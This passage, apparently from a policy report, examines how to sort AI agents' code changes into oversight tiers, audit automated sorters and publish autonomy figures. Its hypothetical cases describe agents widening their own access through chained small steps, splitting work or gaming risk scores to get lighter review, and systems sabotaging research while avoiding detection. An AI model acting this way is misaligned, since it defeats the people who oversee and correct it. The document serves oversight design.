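Splitting is safe when the first line, applied honestly, gives some part a lower tier than the whole task. A file's location isn't enough to establish this. The library in the refactor was in a Tier 2 folder, but a mistake in it could affect a Tier 3 score, so editing it was a Tier 3 change.

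To apply the condition, a company can first check whether the lower part alters anything the upper part uses, such as a function, data file, setting or password. It should also check that it can accept one part and reject the other without breaking anything. Otherwise, the reviewer of the upper part will be under pressure to approve it.

The remaining check concerns the evidence. If an agent changes the grading script in one part of a task and the tests for that script in another, it may build the same misunderstanding into both, and the tests will pass. The tests then have to stay in the same part as the script. Car engineers call a similar problem "dependent failures", which one part of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) covers along with criteria for allowing different elements to coexist.

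The refactor fails the first check, but the agent could instead put the new function in a separate file, switch the 38 charting scripts to it, and leave the old function and the grading script alone. That task belongs entirely in Tier 2. Switching the grading script to the new function would be a second task, in Tier 3, and its reviewer would read both the function and the script.

Research on ordinary software gives some support for splitting these tasks. Programmers call a commit that mixes unrelated changes "tangled". *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) cites a controlled study which suggests that reviewers report fewer false problems when such changes are separated. The number of pieces should usually be manageable, since *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026) cites findings that over 90% of tangled commits mix three or fewer concerns. Those findings may not hold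 for agents, which can do far more in one task than a person would.

A record of how the work was done also helps separate tangled changes. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request-Issue Alignments* (2026) describes a tool that did this with a median accuracy of 91% by using edit histories recorded live. A later tool that was easier to apply widely reached 81%. Recording every edit a programmer makes takes special software and some cooperation, but an agent's session log may already contain the same information. A plausible split can still be wrong. *Atomizer* (2026) gives the example of an automated tool that groups two unrelated changes because both are "fixes".

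Some pull requests also have more than one author. If a researcher edits the grading script herself and an agent does the rest, her edit doesn't count as approval of the agent's work. Chan and colleagues note that companies may have to build systems to track which parts of an output came from AI. Without such a record, a company should treat the whole pull request as the agent's.

The highest-tier rule and the test for splitting apply to a single task at a single moment. They are harder to use when the consequence of a change appears later, in another system, or only in combination with other changes. The following four cases are invented, and the rules drawn from them are illustrative.

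### A notebook filter that later cleans pre-training data

An agent working in a private notebook writes a filter that removes spam from a sample of 10,000 documents. The filter works well, but it discards 38 of the 40 Russian documents because it treats long runs of non-Latin letters as a sign of spam. The researcher is studying English text and doesn't notice. The change is classified as Tier 1, which is correct at this point.

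Two months later, a colleague copies the filter unchanged into the pipeline that prepares two billion documents for pre-training. If the sample was typical, eight million of them are in Russian, and the filter removes 7.6 million of those, so its mistake now affects what a model learns.

A company should therefore count each new use of existing work as a new change, and assign it the tier of that use before the use begins. The old entry can stay in Tier 1, because that tier was accurate when the agent did the work, and revising past quarters every time someone reused code would make the figures impossible to compare.

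The reviewer has to check the whole filter, including parts that nobody has read since the agent wrote them, even if the pull request adds only one correct line that calls it. An agent's outputs need the same review. If the colleague had copied the notebook's list of approved documents instead of its code, the reviewer would have to check the list too.

This rule works only if somebody knows where the work came from, and a filter pasted from a notebook looks the same as one the colleague wrote herself. A company could require a note of the source for anything that enters a Tier 3 system, but people will forget to add it, and an honest colleague may not know that an agent wrote the filter.

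### A one-line change to a large run

An agent notices that a training run on 8,000 chips is progressing slowly and changes one number in the run's settings file. It raises the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the weights, from 0.0003 to 0.003. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $384,000 a day. A learning rate ten times too high may ruin the run within hours, while a smaller error might make the model slightly worse with no obvious cause.

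The edit is Tier 3 because it changes what the model learns. The same line in the settings of a ten-minute experiment would be Tier 1. A settings file should therefore take its tier from the run that loads it, and a file that both small and large runs load should take the higher tier.

A change to a setting that mattered to a director's decision to approve this run should also go back to her. For example, if she approved the run with a learning rate of 0.0003, she hasn't approved it with 0.003.

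Large runs need quick interventions, and sending every adjustment back to a director would be slow. The director could instead approve a range, such as 0.0001 to 0.0005, within which an agent may adjust the rate. An adjustment inside the range would still count as an autonomous change in Tier 3, but the company could report it as a permitted exception.

### A library that training code imports

Twelve projects use a shared library for tidying text. An agent makes the library faster, but its change also replaces any run of spaces with a single space. This is harmless or even an improvement for eleven of the projects, which mostly make charts and reports. The twelfth is the pipeline that prepares pre-training data, including a lot of Python code. Python uses the spaces at the start of a line to mark which lines belong together, so the model now learns from millions of programs that the change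 has broken.

The agent didn't touch the pipeline, so a scheme based only on the edited files would put the change in Tier 2. A library has to take the highest tier of anything that relies on it, whether directly or through another library. NIST's FIPS 199 similarly requires a level of protection for supporting information, such as password files and network routing tables, that matches the most critical information the system handles.

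Applied strictly, this rule would move a lot of ordinary code into Tier 3, because consequential systems rely on many of the same basic libraries as other systems. A company can limit this by having the pipeline load a fixed copy of the library. Agents can then edit the current version as a Tier 2 change, because their edits don't affect the pipeline until someone moves it to a newer copy. That move is a Tier 3 change. The fixed copy separates the tiers as the partition separates systems in a car, provided that agents can't overwrite it.

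When the pipeline moves to the newer copy, the reviewer may face 60 edits at once, made by agents over several months, and the one about spaces will be easy to miss. Until then, the pipeline also goes without repairs, including security fixes. Frequent small upgrades would reduce both problems but would require more reviews.

### Small steps that widen access

In the last case, an agent automates the clean-up of a shared folder. It writes a clean-up script and saves it with the team's other tools. It then adds the script to a list of programs that run every night. Finally, it has the script read the folder's name from a file in the agent's own scratch space, so that the agent can easily change which folder the script tidies. Classified by location, the first two steps are in Tier 2 and the last is in Tier 1.

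The nightly job has permission to alter the reward code because it also makes backups there. By editing a scratch file, the agent can direct the clean-up script to the folder that holds the reward code, and the script will delete or move files with the job's permissions. The agent can then do something that people never agreed to, even though nobody edited an access rule.

Applying the highest-tier rule to each step separately doesn't help, since the highest tier among two Tier 2 changes and one Tier 1 change is Tier 2. The company has to compare what its agents can do after the work with what people have approved. Any extra access should count as one Tier 4 change, in addition to the individual steps, and the company should withdraw it until two people approve it.

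Unlike a search for suspicious sequences, comparing the results in this way works no matter how many steps there were or how far apart they were. The comparison should also cover agents jointly, since one agent could have written the script while another added it to the nightly list. But a list of access rules shows only what each agent may do directly. To find this problem, the company would have to trace what other programs do on an agent's behalf.

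Small steps can also add up within one system. Suppose a company lets agents reduce the weight of a reward signal by up to 5% without approval. After ten 5% reductions, the weight is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its original value, although no single step broke the limit. The limit should apply to the total change since a person last approved the value.

### When too much work rises to the top

The most serious objection to the highest-tier rule is that it could put most work in the upper tiers. Suppose 5% of a company's files are in Tier 3 and the rest are in lower tiers. If a task touches n files at random, the chance that at least one is in Tier 3 is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% for three files, 40% for ten and 87% for 40. Real tasks touch related files, so the true figures would probably be lower, but they would still rise with the number of files. As agents take on larger tasks, more of their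 work will therefore be classified as Tier 3, even if the company's systems don't change.

Human attention won't grow to match. A reviewer with 20 minutes for the 40-file refactor has 30 seconds per file and may well approve the whole change after glancing at the first few. Pistillo and colleagues describe the same pressure in safety monitoring, where people may have to choose between approving AI work without proper scrutiny and handing the review to more AI agents. They calculate that an incident with 5,000 flags could take years to clear at 50 a week, though they accept that reviewers could work faster in an emergency.

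Safe splits and fixed copies of libraries are the best remedies because they reduce the amount of work that actually has high consequences. But they take engineering time, and some systems are too closely connected to separate.

Another remedy is to leave the task in its tier but ask less of the reviewer. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* allows agencies to remove standard protections that don't suit a particular system if they record a defensible reason for each removal. Similarly, a company could let the reviewer of a large refactor read only the grading script and the code it relies on, and leave the charting scripts to automated tests. But people may start copying the same reason into every form.

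A company could also rank the work within a crowded tier. *RA-2 Security Categorization*, an unofficial copy of a NIST security control, describes dividing high-impact systems into "low-high", "moderate-high" and "high-high". This would help the company assign its best reviewers to the most important changes, but it would also create new boundaries to argue about.

Whichever remedy it chooses, the company should test whether its reviewers are still paying attention. Pistillo and colleagues would plant flawed work as well as flawed proposals. They would insert a code change containing a backdoor, for example, and count how much of the flawed work gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They note that the US Transportation Security Administration already does something similar by projecting fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images. Such tests take up reviewers'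 time, and the results may overstate how attentive reviewers usually are, because people are more careful when they suspect a test. The company would also have to remove every planted flaw before the code took effect.

### When tasks arrive in small pieces

Splitting has the opposite weakness. If small changes get less scrutiny, a team in a hurry has a reason to cut its work into pieces that each look minor. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example if an agent learns that short pull requests merge quickly and starts producing more of them.

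Splitting up the task won't hide the edit to the grading script if the company judges each piece by what it can affect, because that edit stays in Tier 3 however small it is. But if the agent submits each charting script in the refactor separately, the company records 38 Tier 2 changes where it might have recorded one, and the edit to the grading script becomes a smaller share of the total. A reviewer who sees only one piece may also not know what the whole task was for.

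The company should give every request an identification number and attach it to all the resulting changes, including those made by other agents that the first agent launches. It would first assign a tier to the whole request, then allow a split only with a recorded explanation of why the parts can't affect each other. Someone other than the agent and the team that requested the work should check a random sample of these explanations. Reviewers could open the full set of changes from any piece, and pieces with the same tier and purpose would count as one change.

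This makes small jobs slower, and it only works if requests are a sensible size. An instruction like "keep the training code in good order" could cover a month of work and thousands of edits. If all those edits had to share a tier, the company would again be sending nearly everything to its most careful reviewers. It could close such a request every day or week and open another under a new number, but a slow series of related changes could then spread across several requests. The checks on total access and total movement would still catch some of these series, but they would miss a set of small edits that gradually made a test easier to pass.

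## Sorting changes automatically and the errors this makes

Agents produce too many changes for people to apply the classification rules to each one. Chan and colleagues expect automated researchers to produce more code, experiments and decisions than people can, all of which may need review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that similar growth has already occurred in Meta's ordinary software, where the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the amount of code per change roughly doubled. The paper attributes over 80% of the increase to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

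Meta's automated reviewer now handles as many as 25,000 changes in a day. At one minute per change, assigning tiers by hand would take 417 hours, or a full working day for about 52 people. A company with this many changes has to sort them with software, using the location of the changed files, the connections between systems, or a language model's judgement of the change.

### Rules on file paths and ownership

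The simplest sorter compares the location of each changed file with a list of patterns. The list might assign the rewards folder to Tier 3 and the notebooks folder to Tier 1. The sorter then outputs the highest tier among the changed files. This method is fast and gives the same answer every time, and anyone can see which rule produced that answer.

Many software projects already keep a similar list. On GitHub, a website that hosts code, a project can include a CODEOWNERS file, which matches file path patterns to the people who should review changes to those files. But these lists are often crude. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025) analysed 645 CODEOWNERS files. Of these, 410 used a pattern that matches every file in the project, and in 244 that pattern was the only rule, so the list couldn't separate reward code from a notebook.

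Meta has measured how well a more careful list works. The company restricts changes at busy times, such as the winter holidays, to avoid outages, and experts used to choose the most important paths to protect. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) applied the experts' list to past changes. The list would have held back 27.3% of all changes and caught 38% of the outages, only about 11 percentage points more than holding back the same number at random. A statistical model that scored each file would have caught 56% while holding back the same number of changes, and one that scored the whole change would have caught 60.8%.

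This tested outage prediction, which is different from identifying consequential systems. A path list could correctly identify the code that matters even if most edits to that code cause no trouble. Still, some of the list's weaknesses would also affect tiers. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) notes that experts had to keep updating the list by hand, and that it treated an edit to a comment like any other change to the file.

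Putting a change to a comment in too high a tier only wastes a reviewer's time. It is more dangerous to put a change in too low a tier because its file is in an ordinary folder, as with the text-tidying library that damaged the Python code in a pre-training run. Sorting by file path also misses anything an agent changes by running a command instead of editing a file, including many access rules.

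### Tracing dependencies and permissions

Tracing requires a map of which programs use which code, which jobs load which settings, and which accounts can write to which storage. The sorter starts at the changed item, follows every link to the systems that rely on it, and outputs the highest tier it reaches. For a change to the text-tidying library, it would follow the links to the data pipeline and then to the training run, and output Tier 3. The sorter should also output this route so that a reviewer can check it.

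When permissions change, the sorter compares what each agent can access before and after, and puts any new access in Tier 4. Some of this information could come from the code that runs the agents. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper on GovAI's website, proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting that code, which is cheaper and safer than watching the agent work.

Tracing fits the classification rules best, but there is little published evidence of its accuracy. The closest example is again from Meta, which ranks its most important services by how critical they are and tags the code that runs as part of them. Abreu and colleagues used the tag as one of about a dozen inputs to a statistical model, so their results don't show how often the tag alone is wrong.

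The typical error is a connection missing from the map. A program may choose which file to load only while it is running, or a researcher may paste a filter from a notebook into a pipeline, and the map will show neither connection. The map also has to cover settings, not just code. Meta (2025) reports that code changes cause more of its incidents than anything else, but that configuration changes are another large category, for which it has had to build separate models. Widely shared libraries cause the opposite problem, placing ordinary changes in a high tier.

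### A language model that judges each change

A company can also give a language model the text of a change, its description and the criteria for each tier, and ask it to assign a tier and a confidence level. Unlike a path rule, the model can distinguish a corrected comment from a new reward rule in the same file.

However, the text of a change may not include the information the model needs to classify it. Ten lines of code that tidy text look harmless unless the model is also given the fact that a pre-training pipeline uses them. The description can also mislead the model, because the agent that made the change usually writes it. If the agent mistakes its edit for a routine clean-up, it will describe it as one, and the model may accept that description.

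Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, tested language models as judges of code changes at Amazon's Prime Video. The test set of 2,980 changes included 149 that had caused incidents, which matched the company's real rate of about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given six labelled examples, caught 116 of the risky changes (77.9%) and missed 33. It flagged roughly 740 changes in total, so only 15.7% of its flags were correct.

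A conventional statistical model caught about as many risky changes with only around ten false alarms. It used measurements of each change, such as code complexity, and a language model had extracted many of them. The number of lines and files changed predicted risk poorly by itself, which is another reason not to judge a change by its size.

These results may not apply directly to sorting changes into tiers. Newer language models could do better than Sonnet 4.5, and judging which system a change affects is probably easier than judging whether it will cause an incident. The statistical model also had the advantage of being trained on changes from the same collection. A company that had never labelled its changes by tier would have nothing to train such a model on.

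### Anthropic's scores for tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, is the largest published example of a language model scoring agents' actions by something close to consequence. It used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API by customers' agents, not calls from Anthropic's own research.

Claude gave each call a score from 1 to 10 for risk and another for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant nothing would happen if the action went wrong, and a 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high one meant it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

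The vast majority of the calls were low-risk, while autonomy varied much more widely. Few groups scored high on both. The riskiest example Anthropic lists, in which agents planted backdoors to steal access keys, averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, though Anthropic suspects that many such cases were security tests. Deploying fixes to live websites averaged 3.6 for risk. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible.

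Anthropic warns that the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them, because Claude used its general judgement instead of fixed criteria for each level. For example, agents that traded cryptocurrency on their own averaged 2.2 for risk, while agents that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Both scores are defensible, but a company would have to define what a score of 3 means before using it as a tier boundary.

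The study also has limitations that would affect a tier sorter. Claude judged each call in isolation, so it couldn't detect a series of small steps that together widened an agent's access. It couldn't reliably tell whether an action was real or a test, or whether a person later reviewed the result. The group averages can also obscure a single dangerous call among many harmless ones.

When Anthropic's staff checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits. The same error in a company's report would make its agents look less autonomous than they are, and a larger sample wouldn't correct it because the error goes mostly in one direction.

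### Meta's diff risk score

Meta has tested an automatic sorter for longer and in more detail, though for a different purpose. Its Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a code change (a "diff") is to cause a serious incident. The company can then hold back the riskiest changes or give them extra review.

The score can't replace a tier because it measures likelihood, and one version even used the number of changes the author had made before. But it shows how well software can find a few important changes among many.

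In the 2024 paper, Abreu and colleagues trained a language model to output 1 for past changes that had caused incidents and 0 for the rest. The risk score is the probability the model gives to 1. They tested it on about 181,000 later changes, 305 of which had caused incidents, and compared it with the statistical model Meta was using.

| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught by the statistical model | Incidents caught by the trained language model |
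|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The language model did better at every level, but the errors were still large. Holding back the riskiest 10% stopped about 18,000 changes, of which 129, or one in 140, would have caused incidents. The other 176 changes that caused incidents got through. Holding back half of all changes would still have missed about 35.

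An imperfect score can still be useful. During the winter 2023 freeze, Meta used a statistical risk model that held back only 16% of changes. Mockus and colleagues report that 42% more changes went through than in the previous year, while outages fell by 52%. The comparison covers only two winters, so other differences between them may explain part of the fall.

More recent work has tried to direct reviewers to the risky part of a change. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, highlighted the two blocks of code that most influenced the model's score. In changes that had caused outages, the highlights covered the faulty lines 53.85% of the time. A reviewer who read only the highlights would have read about a quarter of the changed lines and missed the fault in nearly half of these changes.

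Meta now also uses the score to decide which changes need no human review. In the system that Adams and colleagues describe, most AI-written changes must meet fixed rules, stay within a limit on the risk score and pass a review by a language model. A change that fails any of these checks goes to a person. The system has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and people reversed them a third as often.

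The system is designed to select safe changes, so these rates would be lower even if its review added nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't prove cause and effect. The figures also count only errors that somebody noticed. That may be enough for a website that stops working, but a faulty reward rule can remain in a model's training for months without causing anything that looks like an incident.

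The limit on the score is also relative. A limit at the 50th percentile lets through the safest half of changes, however safe or risky those changes are. If agents started doing much more consequential work, the safest half could include some of it.

People can also respond to a score by changing their work until it passes. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (2026), ran a randomised trial on more than 15,000 of Meta's riskiest code changes. Some authors got an extra reviewer and a warning, which they could bypass by giving a reason. This increased by 9.56% the share of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold. The extra review probably made many of these changes safer, but a lower score alone doesn't establish that a change is safer. An agent that learned which edits got a low tier could exploit this.

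### Why a 95% accurate sorter isn't enough

If consequential changes are a small part of all changes, a sorter's accuracy is misleading. Suppose agents make 100,000 changes, 1,000 of them consequential, and the sorter is right 95% of the time on both kinds.

| | Flagged as consequential | Placed in the low tier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential changes | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Other changes | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
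| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

Only 16% of the flagged changes are consequential, because inconsequential changes are so common that the 5% flagged by mistake far outnumber the 95% of consequential changes flagged correctly. When about five out of six flags are false alarms, reviewers may start approving flagged changes without much thought.

The 50 missed changes are a bigger problem for anyone who reads the company's figures. If people review all 5,900 flagged changes, the company can report that it reviewed 100% of the changes in its top tier. That would be true of the tier as the sorter defined it, but 5% of the consequential changes would have taken effect without review. Readers can't see this from the published figure, because the missed changes are counted in the low tier.

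The company should therefore publish the sorter's error rate for each tier. Overall accuracy is nearly useless here, because a sorter that put all 100,000 changes in the low tier would be 99% accurate and miss every consequential change. With four tiers, the company should also publish how many tiers off the errors are, since a Tier 4 access rule wrongly sorted into Tier 3 still gets one human reviewer, while one sorted into Tier 1 gets none.

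### Auditing the low tier

False alarms are easy to count because a person reviews every flagged change. To find missed changes, someone has to review the low tier too, and a random sample is the obvious way to start.

The sample has to be large. If 50 of the 94,100 changes were missed, an audit of 1,000 has a 59% chance of finding none of them. The company would need to audit about 5,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, which is nearly as much work as reviewing all the flagged changes. Even an audit of 3,000 that found no errors would be weak evidence that few changes were missed, because at the usual 95% confidence level there could still be around 90, or almost 9% of all the consequential ones.

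A better audit would sample most heavily where errors are most likely. Suppose 4,000 of the low-tier changes only just avoided a flag, and 40 of the 50 missed changes are among them. A random audit of 400 of these would find four missed changes on average, and would have a better than 98% chance of finding at least one. The company could then multiply the number found by ten to estimate the total among the 4,000. It would still need a smaller random sample of everything else, because the worst mistakes may be ones the sorter made with high confidence.

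The auditors must also be able to recognise a consequential change. They should trace what the changed system affects instead of reading the same short description as the sorter, or they may repeat its mistakes.

### Sorting upwards when in doubt

A company can put fewer changes in too low a tier by choosing the higher tier whenever the sorter is uncertain. Uncertain cases should include new folders that no path rule covers, systems missing from the map, and changes for which the language model gives no clear answer. Meta's automated reviewer works similarly, accepting a change only if the language model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change is of a kind that Meta considers safe.

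The company can also run several sorters and give each change the highest tier that any of them assigns. Two sorters that are each 95% accurate and make unrelated errors would miss only two or three of the 1,000 consequential changes. They would also flag about 10,650 changes, nearly twice as many as one sorter, and reviewing them would take a lot of time.

In practice, the errors will often be related. Two language models that read the same misleading description may make the same mistake. Combining tracing with a language model is better, because tracing uses the connections between systems and the model uses the content of the change.

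### When the developer's own model assigns the tiers

An AI developer will probably want to use its own model to sort changes. Anthropic used Claude to score the tool calls and its own models for the automation ratings behind its report that Claude leads 26% of its research and development.

A company has practical reasons to sort changes with its own model. The changes contain some of its most valuable secrets, which it won't want to send to a competitor's model, and its own model may know its code best. But the company benefits if the sorter puts fewer changes in the upper tiers. It could try several reasonable prompts and keep the one that flags the fewest changes, without falsifying anything.

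Like an automated reviewer, a sorter built on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots. The changes most likely to be harmful would then be the most likely to escape review.

Upgrading the model that sorts changes could also change the figures. If the share of work in Tier 3 drops that month, readers can't tell whether the agents' work changed or only the sorting. The company should keep a test set of changes sorted by people, preferably including some outsiders, and run both versions of the model on it before switching. The company should keep this set out of the models' training data, and would have to add new examples as its systems changed.

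Having people sort the changes wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because engineers who want their work merged quickly also have a reason to choose a low tier. Somebody without that interest needs to check a sample, whoever does the sorting. Without people checking Claude's answers, Anthropic couldn't have reported that Claude overstated human involvement.

### The sorter's own tier

The sorter determines which changes a person reviews, so it is a consequential system. Its path lists, maps, prompts, thresholds and choice of model belong in Tier 4 for the same reason as the file that records each system's tier.

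The sorter shouldn't be able to decide the tier of a change to itself. A fixed rule outside its control should send any such change to two people, even if the change looks trivial. Meta changed a single number, moving the limit on its risk score from the 25th to the 50th percentile, and doubled the share of changes that could pass that check.

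## Turning tiers into figures

Once a company has sorted its changes into tiers, it can count all the changes and the autonomous ones in each tier. It can then publish a rate for each tier or combine the tiers into a single number. Quarters A, B and C from the earlier invented example show how much this choice matters. The calculations below assume that every change is in the right tier, and sorting errors would affect every result.

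### Three outputs from the same counts

The simplest output is a table with one rate per tier:

rate in a tier = autonomous changes in the tier ÷ all changes in the tier

Nobody has to choose weights, and growth in notebook work can't affect the rate for reward code. The mix of work within a tier can still shift, but that is a smaller problem. The main drawback is that readers get several numbers when they may want one.

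A volume-weighted share produces one number by giving each change a weight, v, that depends on its tier. For notebooks (n) and consequential systems (c),

volume-weighted share = (vₙ × autonomousₙ + v꜀ × autonomous꜀) ÷ (vₙ × allₙ + v꜀ × all꜀)

If a notebook change has a weight of 1 and a consequential change a weight of 100, quarter A comes to (6,000 + 1,000) ÷ (10,000 + 100,000), or 6.4%.

A fixed-weight index gives a weight, k, to each tier as a whole, however many changes it contains. The weights add up to 1, and r is the rate in each tier:

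fixed-weight index = (kₙ × rₙ) + (k꜀ × r꜀)

With 0.1 for notebooks and 0.9 for consequential systems, quarter A comes to 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 1%, or 6.9%.

| Quarter | Notebook rate | Consequential rate | Unweighted share | Volume-weighted share (1 and 100) | Fixed-weight index (0.1 and 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 54.6% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 49.3% | 28.6% | 23.0% |
| C | 60% | 1% | 58.6% | 17.9% | 6.9% |

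Both weighted figures rise sharply in quarter B, when agents made 200 unapproved changes to consequential systems instead of 10. The unweighted share fell.

But the volume-weighted share also nearly triples in quarter C, although neither rate changed. In quarter A, consequential changes have 91% of the total weight (100,000 of 110,000). Quarter C has four times as many notebook changes, so consequential changes have only 71% (100,000 of 140,000), and the high notebook rate counts for more. Weighting each change therefore makes the mix effect larger here, at 11.5 points compared with 3.9 for the unweighted share.

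The fixed-weight index is the same in A and C because it depends only on the rates. Similarly, a price index with a fixed basket of goods doesn't rise just because people buy more of the expensive goods.

However, leaving out volume means the index can stay the same when agents make many more unapproved changes. If the company made ten times as many consequential changes and the rate stayed at 1%, agents would make 100 unapproved changes instead of 10, and the index would still be 6.9%. The index also swings widely when a tier has few changes. In a quarter with only five consequential changes, one autonomous change would add 18 points, and in a quarter with no consequential changes, the index couldn't be calculated.

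### How far the result depends on the weights

The weight of 100 was arbitrary. The table shows the volume-weighted share for other weights, with a notebook change always counting as 1.

| Weight of a consequential change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6% | 49.3% | 58.6% |
| 10 | 30.5% | 44.0% | 48.2% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 28.6% | 17.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 21.2% | 3.3% |

Quarter C appears to have the most autonomy with a weight of 10, but quarter B does with a weight of 100. The order switches at a weight of about 21, so the choice between 20 and 25 would determine which quarter looked worse, even though there is very little reason to prefer either weight.

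The fixed-weight index has the same problem. If the consequential tier has a weight of 0.3, the index falls from 42.3% in quarter A to 41.0% in quarter B. With a weight of 0.5 it rises from 30.5% to 35.0%, and with 0.99 it rises from 1.6% to 20.3%. A company that chose its weights after seeing the counts could therefore report a slight fall or an almost thirteenfold rise from the same data. Companies should publish their weights before the quarter starts and keep them for several years.

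### An order without numbers

The illustrative scheme ranks access rules above reward code and reward code above charting libraries, but it doesn't establish whether an access rule matters twice as much as a charting library or ten thousand times as much. Using the tier numbers as weights would be wrong, because it would treat four unapproved notebook edits as being as serious as one unapproved change to a safety monitor.

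One could try to derive weights from the time a mistake wastes. In an earlier invented example, a wrong notebook edit wasted one hour and a wrong reward edit wasted 2,000, which suggests a weight of 2,000. But those hours don't include the harm to someone who took bad advice from the model, and there is no accepted way to convert that harm into computing time. A single weight also has to cover everything in a tier, and Tier 4 includes both a rule that lets an agent read old charts and one that lets it rewrite the reward code.

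Readers who agree on which tier matters more can sometimes agree on whether the index rose or fell, even if they disagree about the exact weights. Between quarters A and B, the notebook rate fell by 10 points and the consequential rate rose by 19, so the fixed-weight index rises for anyone who gives the consequential tier at least half of the weight. If the notebook rate had fallen by 30 points instead, the index would fall with equal weights but rise with weights of 0.1 for the notebook tier and 0.9 for the consequential tier. Readers need the rate for each tier to tell whether the choice of weights changes the direction, so a company that publishes an index should publish the table of rates beside it.

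### Small counts in the top tier

Percentages also work badly where the numbers are small, as they should be in the top tier. Suppose a company makes 300 top-tier changes in a quarter and none is autonomous. If it counted every change correctly, the rate for that quarter was zero. But a reader probably wants to know how reliably the company's approval rule works, and 300 changes are a small sample for that. If each change had a 1% chance of getting past the rule, the chance of none doing so in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be about 1%, or about three changes in the next 300.

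Small counts also vary a lot by chance. Suppose agents make an average of two autonomous changes to the top tier per quarter, at random times. About 41% of quarters will have one or none, and about 32% will have three or more. A move from one to three would appear in a report as a 200% increase, though nothing about the agents or the rules had changed.

Splitting approved changes into smaller pieces would also lower the rate, while the count of autonomous changes stayed the same.

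For the top tier, a company should therefore lead with the count and describe each case, because a rate of 0.7% doesn't show how much the cases differ. Of two autonomous changes, one might be an agent withdrawing access during an alarm, which the illustrative scheme allows, and the other an agent giving itself write access to the reward code.

Pistillo and colleagues likewise ask for a description, not a percentage, when an agent makes a decision that the company had reserved for people. Chan and colleagues list what a record should contain when an AI system tries to subvert research work, for example by sabotaging an experiment:

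- what the system tried to do, and when
- the task, the model and how much autonomy it had
- how the company found out
- the damage it caused, or could have caused if it had succeeded
- why it happened, including whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions

The same fields would suit any autonomous change in the top tier, including honest mistakes. Chan and colleagues caution that the count of subversion attempts could be far too low, because AI systems may try to avoid detection. A rising count is also ambiguous, since it can mean worse behaviour or better monitoring. The third item in the list helps to distinguish the two.

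Few people would read 200 descriptions for quarter B. A company in that position could group similar cases and describe the most severe ones in full, but 200 exceptions to a rule that requires human approval would already be the most important fact in the report.

### Banks' risk weights

Banking regulators have used weights for decades, so their experience is a good test of the idea. A bank's capital is the money from its shareholders, including profits it has kept, that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators require enough capital for the risks a bank takes, and measure this with a ratio:

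risk-based capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying the value of each loan or bond by a percentage that reflects its risk and adding up the results. Suppose a bank holds $100 billion each of government bonds, mortgages and company loans, with weights of 0%, 50% and 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are $150 billion. If it has $8 billion of capital, its capital ratio is 5.3%.

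Many large banks are allowed to use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. If this bank's models reduced the weights to 30% for mortgages and 60% for company loans, its risk-weighted assets would be $90 billion and its ratio would be 8.9%, even though its loans and capital were unchanged.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) tested how far such estimates agree. The committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, asked 32 large banks to assess the same governments, banks and companies as borrowers, so any differences came from the methods of the banks and their supervisors. It then calculated how far each bank's capital ratio would move from 10% if the bank used the group's median weights instead of its own. The ratio would move by less than one percentage point for 22 banks and by as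 much as two points for the most extreme, so a reported 10% could have been about 8% or 12%. This calculation assumes that each bank would differ from the median by as much on its other loans of these types.

The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk, but disagreed on how likely each borrower was to default and how much the bank would then lose. They disagreed on these figures even though banks have far more records of failed loans than AI developers have of harmful changes.

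They disagreed most about governments and least about companies. The committee suggested that a lack of data was one reason, since the borrowers in the test rarely default. AI developers will have a similar problem, because they can learn a lot from common notebook errors but may never have seen a disastrous change to an access rule. The top tier's weight, which matters most to the result, would therefore have the least evidence to support it.

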